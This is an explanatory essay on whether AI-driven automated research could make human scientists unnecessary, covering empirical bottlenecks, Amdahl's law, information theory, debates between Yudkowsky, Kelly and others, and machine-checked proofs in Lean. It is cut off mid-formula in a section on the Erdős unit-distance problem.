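# Whether automated research will remove the need for human scientists

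## What is being automated, and what would make scientists unnecessary

In automated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the steps between a question and its conclusion. The ambition goes back to the 1960s, when researchers on Stanford University's DENDRAL project wrote software that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. Laboratory robots and large language models came later. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read papers, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and draft the article. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of this history, King (2026) concludes that machines can already do the individual components of science and that the hard part now is combining them.

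Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Even if he is right, whether human scientists would still be needed depends on which parts of research machines can take over and which part limits how fast research moves.

### The research cycle, in one yeast experiment

Suppose a biologist chooses to study which genes allow baker's yeast to make the amino acid lysine. Her hypothesis is that one particular gene is involved, because it resembles a lysine gene in another fungus. If she is right, yeast without that gene will starve on food that lacks lysine and grow normally once she adds some. To test this prediction, she designs an experiment that compares ordinary yeast with yeast lacking the gene, each grown with and without lysine, in several copies.

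To carry out the test, she pipettes the cultures into a plastic plate and leaves it in a warm incubator for a day or two, while an instrument records how cloudy each well becomes (more cells make it cloudier). She then turns the readings into growth rates, checks whether the differences are larger than the scatter between copies, and judges what the result means. If the altered yeast starved without lysine and recovered with it, the result supports her hypothesis. If it grew anyway, she may be wrong about the gene, a second gene may do the same job, or somebody may have mislabelled the plate. Each interpretation calls for a different next experiment, and the cycle starts again.

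*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides the research process more finely, into nine tasks, because it includes reading the literature, ethics approval, writing up and publication. It classes only one task, carrying out the experiment, as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

### AI scientists and self-driving laboratories

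An AI scientist is a system that links several research steps, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it, with little human input. Most of today's examples combine a language model with a search tool for published papers, a way to run code, a second copy of the model that criticises drafts, and a memory. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) finds that a minority of these systems also control laboratory hardware.

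In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A machine that pipettes a thousand plates overnight from a biologist's list is automated, but the biologist still chooses the experiments. Murphy makes this point in *What is Automated Science?* with a comparison to cars, which had drive-by-wire controls while a driver still had to steer. Such a machine lacks a closed loop, a cycle in which the result of one experiment decides the next without a person stepping in. Many algorithm-guided studies also lack one. In the arrangement that *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* calls piecewise, a person carries the data from the instrument to the algorithm and the algorithm's next settings back to the instrument.

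The table shows which of the six steps each kind of system typically covers. It draws on King's survey and on *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025).

| Step | AI scientist that works only in software | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | A person usually sets the field and the goal | A person sets the goal |
| Forming a hypothesis | Yes | Sometimes; many systems only search a range of conditions that a person has laid down |
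| Designing a test | Yes | Yes, within the limits of its equipment |
| Carrying it out | Only if the test is a computation | Yes, though people restock and repair it |
| Analysing the data | Yes | Yes |
| Judging what the result means | Drafts an interpretation for people to check | Updates its own model; people judge the wider meaning |

The categories overlap. The robot scientist Adam counts as both an AI scientist and a self-driving laboratory, because it formed hypotheses about yeast genes and used laboratory robots to test them in growth experiments much like the one above. But people still do most of the work in the top row. Bisht and colleagues note that in several celebrated results, human researchers had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success.

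A trial in October 2026 went somewhat further. Google and the company Molecule.one combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's chemistry platform, Maria, and asked the combined system to propose its own research idea. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the researchers set the general area with only light guidance, such as a request for valuable new reagents and for reactions that run in a single vessel. Within three days, the system had chosen a specific problem in that area, removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule, and proposed a way to do it with a detailed experimental plan.

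### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Arguments about AI and science often conflate three claims: that AI can do the reasoning in research, that research no longer depends on waiting for experiments, and that research no longer needs people. Someone can consistently accept any of these claims and reject the next.

Even if AI could reason as well as the best biologist alive, the yeast would still take a day or two to grow, and until then nobody would know whether a second gene was compensating for the missing one. The Molecule.one project ran into a similar surprise. Nearly all of its first 384 experiments used the same two starting materials, which turned out to react badly with each other. Neither the human chemists nor the AI had foreseen this. Perhaps a better model would have, and the researchers think more computing power would fix some of the system's weaknesses. But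 foreseeing more problems would not by itself make experiments unnecessary. When the time, cost or scarcity of experiments and observations limits the pace of research, rather than a lack of ideas, the research has an empirical bottleneck.

Even if research no longer had to wait for experiments, it would still need people. Mathematics has been in that position for more than two thousand years, and throughout that time it has needed mathematicians to find proofs and decide which statements were worth proving. The need for people would remain until machines could do those things too.

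The need for experiments does not imply a need for humans, because machines can run experiments. Even if every hypothesis had to wait a year for its test, science could conceivably continue without any human taking part.

Laboratory robots break down in practice. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) studied three typical faults (a transfer that stops halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped glass vial) and built a remote control that lets a person steer the robot arm to fix them. They criticize current designs for often assuming near-perfect automation. These laboratories therefore depend on people, but the person who fixes such faults need not be a scientist, and sturdier robots could remove the need for anyone to do it.

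Scientists would be unnecessary if a set of machines could do all six steps at least as well as people do, including choosing the question and making the final judgement, and could recover from its own faults. The field's scales for grading autonomy differ on whether full autonomy requires this much. Tobias and Wahab grade laboratories on five levels, and put most present-day systems at level three, the best at level four and none at level five. Even at level five, a human manager sets the research goals, so science could be fully automated by their standard and still employ people. King's scale also ends at five, but its top level requires a system to pick out important problems for itself.

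Some authors think people should keep that job whatever machines can do. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, argue that humans should always stay involved because the choice of a research question depends on a society's changing needs and values. This argument is about what is desirable, so it would still stand if a machine could choose questions very well. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, make a claim about ability instead: human judgment will remain indispensable in at least some stages of research. They say this is a working assumption for perhaps the next ten years, so their model is not evidence for it. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, already sees cases in which the scientist does little more than define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. That role is much smaller than the one scientists used to have,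 but it still includes the top row of the table.

### How much faster a project becomes

If AI speeds up the reasoning and leaves the experiments alone, a formula from computer engineering gives the overall gain. Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967, to show why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where f is the share of the original time that becomes k times faster and S is the speed-up of the whole. The derivation takes one line. Let the whole job last one unit of time. The part that nobody has improved still takes 1 − f, the improved part takes f/k, and S is the old total divided by the new one.

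A ten-month project might consist of six months of reading, planning, coding and analysis and four months of experiments, so that f = 0.6. If AI does the six months' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.6 months and the project takes 4.6, a speed-up of about 2.2. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes four months, about eighteen days less, and the speed-up is 2.5. If AI does that work ten times faster and the experiments also run twice as fast, the project takes two months less than it would with the original experiment speed.

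The formula applies whatever the reason the remaining share is slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI-assisted work, where the slow part is human thought about whatever is new in a task. In the essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the researcher Blekhman points to legal agreements between universities, visas, hiring and peer review. These also cause delays, but they are not empirical bottlenecks, and science run by machines might do without many of them.

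Real figures for f are scarce. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took 52 of those months. If those tasks were completed instantly, the projects would take 20 months, a speed-up of 3.6 times. The sample is small, and "cognitive" is defined broadly enough to include months of waiting for journals. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round.

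They also work through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of biological processes that nobody can speed up. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months. Making the laboratory work 25 times faster as well cuts it to 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for the biological processes. By then, most of the human labour could be gone from the project.

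Amdahl's law treats the amount of work as fixed, which is its main weakness as a model of research. Good reasoning can make some experiments unnecessary, even if it doesn't make any of them faster. Murphy describes a study of how drugs affect the location of proteins in cells, in which software chose the experiments whose outcomes it could predict least well. The software produced a model with 92% accuracy after 29% of the possible experiments. Automation can also add work, if a machine produces hypotheses faster than the laboratory can test them.

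### One result sooner, or many results at once

A biologist who fills all 96 wells of a standard laboratory plate with different yeast strains gets 96 results together, but none arrives sooner than a single result would. Reports of acceleration often treat getting more results at once as if it were getting each result faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that did 688 experiments in eight days, running 16 in parallel. Each would have taken half a day by hand, so they put the speed-up at about 40 times. But if the 43 batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours. The gain came mostly from running many experiments at once and never stopping.

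For some purposes, running experiments in parallel is as good as running them faster. A chemist who wants the best of 400 catalysts can test them all in one batch. Parallel work helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten two-day rounds take twenty days, however many incubators the laboratory owns. In the Molecule.one project, the software planned its 384 experiments in thirty minutes. Human chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that. Nearly every well contained the incompatible materials, so the size of the batch gave little protection against the mistake. Human chemists found the cause, and a second round with different materials succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. The whole project took a month.

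### Why the cost of a test matters

Researchers can find out that they are wrong much more easily in some fields than in others. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. Bisht and colleagues point out that for a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months and produces a result that somebody must still interpret. They therefore think autonomous discovery is more tractable in mathematics, and they do not dispute claims of it there. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

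This report orders its cases by the time and resources a test requires, from mathematics through machine-learning research, protein structures, robotic laboratories and new medicines to the search for dark matter, where a test may need an instrument that takes years to build. If experiments set the pace of research, AI should speed up a field less when its tests require more time and resources. If mathematics still needs people even though its tests require almost none, it must need them for some reason other than experiments.

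## The argument that science measures ignorance by experiment

A common argument against the idea that AI could finish science is that scientists study facts nobody can work out from a desk. It runs as follows:

1. The facts science seeks could have been otherwise.
2. Reasoning alone cannot settle facts that could have been otherwise.
3. Experiments reduce uncertainty about these facts, but never to zero.
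4. So science has no final state of full understanding that a clever enough reasoner could reach from its desk.

The role of the yeast gene is a fact of this kind. Evolution might have given yeast a different route to lysine, or two routes, without contradiction. By contrast, anyone who proves that there is no largest prime number has shown that there could not have been one. The biologist has to grow the yeast to find out what the gene does, and even a clear result leaves some chance that a colleague mislabelled the plate.

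On this view, research is a way of measuring ignorance. Scientists state how uncertain a claim is, then use experiments to reduce that uncertainty by a measured amount.

### Where the argument comes from

The physicist Richard Feynman often spoke about the uncertainty that remains after an experiment. In *The Value of Science* (1955), he said that a scientist who doesn't know an answer is ignorant, one who has a hunch is uncertain, and one who is nearly sure is still in some doubt. Boston University's *Analects of the Core* reprints the passage, in which he calls scientific knowledge "a body of statements of varying degrees of certainty", none of them absolutely certain. He did not think this uncertainty was a defect. In *A Satisfactory Philosophy of Ignorance*, he says that living without knowing is easy and that he wants to know how people get to know.

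But uncertainty can become too small to matter without reaching zero. Nobody plans experiments to check whether blood circulates, for example. If scientists could settle every question that well, science would be finished for practical purposes.

Stuart Firestein, a Columbia University neuroscientist who wrote the book *Ignorance*, gives a reason to expect that science won't come to an end. In his Nautilus essay *Certainly Not*, he writes that scientists use facts as raw material for new questions, and that good science creates as much ignorance as knowledge. He is generalising from how science has gone so far, which makes an end to science look unlikely but doesn't prove that the questions are endless. The claim that science has no final state is therefore less secure than the claim that nobody could reach such a state by reasoning alone.

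John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has a more hopeful view. *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, a Scientific American opinion article about that year's prizes, cites him in support of the argument. According to the article, an AI cannot use pure logic to discover the nature of dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up most of the matter in the universe, and will have to rely on observations from a physical detector. The article then mentions a 2018 essay in which Hopfield called physics "a point of view", and interprets this as the belief that the world can be understood quantitatively solely through careful experiment and observation.

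The blog post *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes a memoir in which Hopfield says that people can take anything apart, do experiments, and use the results to build a quantitative understanding of how it behaves, given effort, ingenuity and adequate resources. So he agrees that understanding depends on experiments, but he emphasizes how much people can understand, and he doesn't say in this passage that understanding must stay incomplete.

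### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory makes the argument more exact. It measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The uncertainty H is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 2 bits for four. An experiment's information gain is the expected fall in H over its possible results.

Suppose the biologist thinks it equally likely that her gene is involved in making lysine and that it isn't, and her test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Whatever the result, she will then give the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Her remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), which is about 0.47 bits, so the test removes about 0.53. The same calculation for other tests gives:

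| How often the test is right | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A test that can be wrong cannot remove the whole bit. Repeating it helps, but less each time. Two independent tests that are each 90% accurate remove about 0.74 bits together, of which the second adds only 0.21. If the tests share a flaw, such as the same mislabelled stock of yeast, the second adds even less.

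Information gain is an average over possible results, so a single result can leave a scientist less sure than before. If the biologist starts out 99% confident and a test that is 90% accurate goes against her, her confidence falls to about 92% and her uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 0.41. Before running the test, she should expect it to remove only about 0.025 bits. An experiment that would be very informative for someone undecided adds little, on average, for someone who is nearly sure. A search that finds nothing can also have a measurable gain, so physicists who fail to find dark matter can still publish limits on what it might be.

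A weakness of the calculation is that it covers only the hypotheses somebody has listed. Understanding Uncertainty's *Uncertainty in Science* gives the example of a box of eggs that all have double yolks. A simple calculation might put the odds against this at a trillion to one. But packers can detect double-yolked eggs and box them together, and a supermarket was selling such boxes. The statistician telling the story had never thought of this explanation until someone told him.

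Scientists can partly guard against this by looking for uncertainty in more places. In Issues in Science and Technology (2025), a measurement scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a framework that covers the assumptions behind a hypothesis and the conclusions as well as the experimental details. But scientists cannot assign a probability to an explanation nobody has thought of. For similar reasons, the preface to *Willful Ignorance*, a history of probability, warns against using probability as the only measure of uncertainty. If anything, this strengthens the case for experiments, since scientists often learn from a surprising result that they had not considered every explanation.

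### When more thought can replace an experiment

Imagine a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion its data support. Anything it could work out next would follow from data it already has, so its probabilities already take that into account. If it expected another hour of thought to make it more confident that the gene was involved, it ought to be more confident now. In symbols, if D is the data and f(D) is anything the reasoner could compute from them, then

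P(hypothesis | D and f(D)) = P(hypothesis | D)

and the information gain from computing f(D) is zero. This reasoner can learn more about the world only by observing it.

No real reasoner is in this position. Suppose the altered yeast grew without lysine, and the biologist suspects that a second gene is doing the same job. The yeast genome is already in a public database. If she searches it and finds another gene much like the first, she becomes more confident in her explanation without a new experiment, because she is using data she had but hadn't yet consulted. She still needs to experiment on more yeast to learn whether the second gene really makes lysine.

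Reasoning alone therefore cannot establish the facts scientists look for, but reasoning about existing data can establish more of them than people have so far. How far an AI could get without new experiments depends on how much human scientists have missed in that data.

### *That Alien Message*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks human scientists have missed almost everything. He makes the case with a short story in *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as ones and zeros. After a month and a half the changes stop, leaving a grid of about 4.2 million bits.

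Scientists spend the next ten years studying the grid and end up with two main theories. One is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Then a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories. When the third grid arrives ten years later, the scientists have to revise their account of how the objects move. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as the scientists expect.

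The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe as a computer simulation. The humans learn enough about alien physics and psychology to trick someone in the aliens' world into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The episode takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not prefer it to Newton's theory.

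He accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. On average, each new bit can eliminate at most half of the probability still spread over a reasoner's hypotheses, and bits that are redundant or uncorrelated with the thing in question add nothing. But he thinks this limit is far above anything humans achieve. Thirty perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and one uncompressed frame of ordinary video holds millions of bits. His standard for using every bit is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the evidence. Nobody could run it, because it would take infinite computing power.

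The story shows what Yudkowsky means, but it isn't evidence that he is right, since he decided what his scientists would discover. It also gives observation a larger role than its moral suggests. A planet of geniuses thinks for ten years and still has two theories left, then chooses between them using about two minutes of new data.

Evidence from real programs is hard to find. In the 2009 discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone pointed to a program that found physical laws in measurements. Another participant objected that its creators had told it what kind of law to look for, in a case where they knew this would work. Someone who was evidently Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it didn't support his claim.

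### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical case on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they begin by conceding that experiments would slow a fast thinker down. They compare this to a shopping trip on which a faster car saves travelling time but none of the time spent choosing groceries, which is Amdahl's law again. But they think the comparison is too pessimistic, because a better thinker can also do something about the time in the shop. An AI could:

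- realise that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick and less reliable tests in parallel
- run several complicated tests at once and untangle the data afterwards
- build something that does the experiments faster, such as a single bacterium whose genes code for every drug it wants to make
- build a device that would work under any of its ten best guesses, and skip the tests.

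The arithmetic of information gain partly supports this argument. If five independent tests are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 99.1% of the time, slightly better than a single 99% test. A laboratory that can run all five in parallel in a day doesn't need a 99% test that takes a month. But the errors have to be independent, and they weren't in the first round of the Molecule.one project, where nearly every experiment shared the same flaw.

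Most of the items on the list speed up experiments without removing the need for them. Using earlier observations avoids a new test, but somebody had to make those observations. Building for every likely case works only if one of those cases turns out to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the engineers behind the GPS satellites hedged in this way, by programming in one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. They could do this because they had two well-developed theories to choose between. A biologist who doesn't know why a drug is toxic doesn't have a short list of well-developed explanations to work from.

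Their main example of people working around a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years. The researchers sped up by using better methods and equipment to measure DNA, not by inferring the genome from what biologists already knew.

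Einstein is a better example of reasoning replacing an experiment. Eight years passed before astronomers tested his prediction that the sun bends light, during the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't have to wait, because his theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Scientists gave this less weight because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares see the insistence on new observations as a safeguard against hindsight bias and cheating that a good reasoner wouldn't need.

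They are right about the logic. Whether a theory makes old data more probable doesn't depend on when anyone collected the data. A theorist can adjust a theory until it fits, but a reasoner that kept honest track of its adjustments could allow for them. However, Einstein could work from his desk because astronomers had already found the oddity in Mercury's orbit. It amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century, and finding it took very precise measurements of the planet's position over a long time.

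Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for data may well constrain an AI, but much less than people assume. They don't claim that experiments will become unnecessary, and their conclusion is compatible with every premise of the argument they are answering, unless that argument is read in its most literal sense. They dispute how much the argument matters in practice.

### Why some answers still have to wait

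Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, expects the constraint to be severe. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he coins the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. He also argues that no intelligence could come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by reviewing every past experiment on nuclear fission.

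Kelly also points out that experiments on living things take calendar time. A computer can run a simulated cell faster than a real one, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which age no faster. This is his best point, and nothing on Yudkowsky and Soares's list fully answers it. Researchers might test ageing faster by measuring an early chemical sign, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow old at least once to learn whether the sign is reliable.

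He overstates his case when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. They would probably find something in the data from existing colliders. It is hard to say how much, and neither he nor Yudkowsky offers a way to estimate it.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that it could not. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames of video, perhaps including that objects exist, have three dimensions and can accelerate. But once it had worked out that apples fall with constant acceleration, it would learn almost nothing from the 21st frame that it hadn't learned from the first twenty. Higher resolution wouldn't help either if the relevant information never reached the camera.

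More frames wouldn't help, because they don't contain the relevant evidence. Newton's theory is that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much, and the apples may disturb the air in a way that pushes them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

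A viewer who knew only the video could also explain it more simply than Newton did. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass illustrate the problem, because both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

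Titotal attacks a slightly stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky said that the superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration, and titotal, who acknowledges that the passage has more than one reading, takes this to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. A machine that can list every simple set of equations will include general relativity, but listing a hypothesis doesn't reduce uncertainty about it. For that, the machine needs observations that would look different if the hypothesis were false, and three frames of an apple would look the same either way.

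The two also agree on more than it first seems. Yudkowsky's own limit excludes bits that are redundant or uncorrelated with the question, and titotal argues that nearly all the bits in a video of an apple are redundant or uncorrelated. Titotal grants that an AI with the same information as human physicists could have found the laws of physics much faster than they did, but it couldn't have skipped the experiments that isolated one variable at a time.

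### When the rules are known and the outcome isn't

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason why AI won't finish science, which he calls computational irreducibility. Even if scientists knew all of a system's rules, they might have no quick way to find out what it will do. A planet's orbit is reducible, because a formula can give the planet's position a thousand years from now without working through the years between. An irreducible system has no such formula, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through every step.

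Wolfram came across the phenomenon in 1981, when he ran every rule in a simple family of cellular automata. One of them, rule 30, produced behaviour far more complicated than he had expected from such a simple rule. His general explanation is that nearly everything that happens in nature is a computation, and that these computations are at most equivalent in sophistication to the ones people and AIs can do. If so, a predictor cannot systematically work out what a system will do faster than the system does it.

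Wolfram tested the idea on a small scale by training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and asking it to continue new ones. It did well where the behaviour was simple, but where it was complicated, the network was often roughly right and missed the details. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It also had to predict the pattern without running the rule, whereas the AI scientists described earlier can write and run code. Wolfram says that an AI able to run the rule would get everything right, but would have to do every step.

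He doesn't think this makes science hopeless, because irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with limited effort. Scientists mostly work in those. AI may help to find more of them, but he thinks there are infinitely many, so there will always be more to discover. If he is right, this is better support than Firestein's generalisation for the claim that science has no final state. But it depends on his principle that natural processes and human or machine reasoning are equivalent in sophistication, which is still a conjecture.

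Irreducibility is also a limit on computing, and it doesn't by itself show that anyone needs experiments, since a large enough computer could work through the steps. In practice, though, the easiest way to find out how a system behaves is sometimes to measure it. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in table salt. But one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, and describing those electrons fully, using only ten grid points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and check them by measuring real crystals.

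Writers disagree about how much this would hold back a very capable AI. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unbounded cognitive ability would run into limits in some areas, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers a similar argument by saying that heavy computing requirements don't make an AI weak, since there are ways around them, such as using more hardware, and a small advantage in intelligence can produce a large advantage in results. His main question is whether an AI could outperform people, which it could do without exact predictions. For example, an AI that has to wait for the same crystal measurement as everyone else might still choose a better crystal.

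### Who has to do the observing

A modest version of the argument holds up against these objections. Better reasoning can draw more from old data and lead to faster, better-chosen experiments, but it cannot replace observations that nobody has made. Science will require new observations as long as there are open questions about facts that could have been otherwise.

The argument does not depend on who makes the observations. The yeast test removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty whether a biologist or a camera reads the plate. Concluding that science will always need human scientists requires another premise, which might be called the human-observer premise. It can mean that only people can make or interpret the necessary observations, or that the work counts as science only if people take part in it.

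Writers who defend the need for experiments often add this premise without arguing for it. Scientific American moves from the need for a physical detector to the claim that science also needs human experts, who will ask questions an AI can't, but it gives no evidence that an AI can't ask them. In his original essay, Kelly expected a very advanced AI to ask questions that no human would. But a later version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, ends by saying that intelligence has to be combined with data, experience, imagination, perseverance and intuition, and that people can supply these. A machine with good instruments can supply at least the data.

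Of Two Minds' *The Prepared Mind*, which draws on interviews with Firestein, does argue for the premise. It describes how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in 1958. They had reason to think the cells would respond to spots of light, but for about a month they found nothing. Then, while they were changing a glass slide in the projector, a cell began firing rapidly in response to the faint shadow of the slide's edge. The cell was sensitive to lines at a particular angle, a property nobody had been looking for.

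Firestein thinks people learn to notice such things through years of hands-on work, much of it unsuccessful. The worry is that automated laboratories, whose designers try to remove every deviation from the protocol, would have removed the shadow as well. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra, describes a related problem with traditional automation, where a run can fail without any visible sign until someone sees in the readings that a sample grew when nothing should have grown.

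These are good reasons to doubt that current automated laboratories would notice everything a trained scientist does, but weaker reasons to think that no machine ever could. The article recommends building systems that flag odd results instead of discarding them, and its writer has no doubt that engineers will make AI that can tell when a result is wrong. The 1958 discovery also shows how much the scientists depended on the experiment. Hubel and Wiesel were trained observers with a sensible hypothesis, but they learned it was wrong only because of an accident with a slide.

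Other writers argue that science without people would not really be science. The physicist Iulia Georgescu distinguishes discovery from understanding. She writes in *Science Needs Scientists* that AI will be very useful but that scientists still have to engage with the work themselves. According to Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, fully automating science would turn it into a caricature of itself. Better machines could not refute this kind of claim, because it concerns what science is for rather than what machines are able to do.

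## Mathematics, where research needs no experiments

Mathematics is a good test of these claims because mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments. They do run calculations to look for patterns, but checking individual cases can't prove a claim about every number, and no observation could overturn a correct proof.

A shortage of people able to do the thinking has held mathematics back. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* gives an example from the physicist Edward Witten. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for putting Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces, on a sound mathematical footing. The work was very complicated, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

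### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the statement in Lean, where "a is even" means that a = 2m for some whole number m. Given a = 2m and b = 2n, they have to supply a whole number whose double is a + b. They offer m + n and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms, or theorems it has already checked. If they had offered m + n + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

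The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds, so mathematicians can use it on the work of an AI they don't trust. But it only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the author has declared them as natural numbers, so a careless statement can be true for reasons unrelated to the original question. An author can also use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in the proof, or add an axiom that assumes the answer.

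Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of open problems for testing AI, uses a program called Comparator to guard against gaps in proofs and added axioms. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement the organisers supplied, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. Somebody still has to check that the organisers' statement captures the problem mathematicians care about.

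### Training by trial and error

Quick checking also makes it easier to train AI. Reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour, as an OpenAI researcher explained to Scientific American. A model might write a hundred attempts at a proof, of which the kernel accepts three. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like those three, and the process repeats with another problem. A participant in a Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) compared this to AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go. Nobody has to grade the attempts, and the model can't earn a reward with an argument that merely looks right. A biologist training a model this way on yeast genes would have to wait a day or two for each round of results.

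Lean is only part of the explanation. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and former medallists graded its answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and letting the model think for hours. Mathematics suits this kind of training even without a formal checker, because many exercises have known answers.

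### The 80-year-old conjecture

An early claim that AI had solved open mathematical problems was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

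The result that OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 was different. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right size gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

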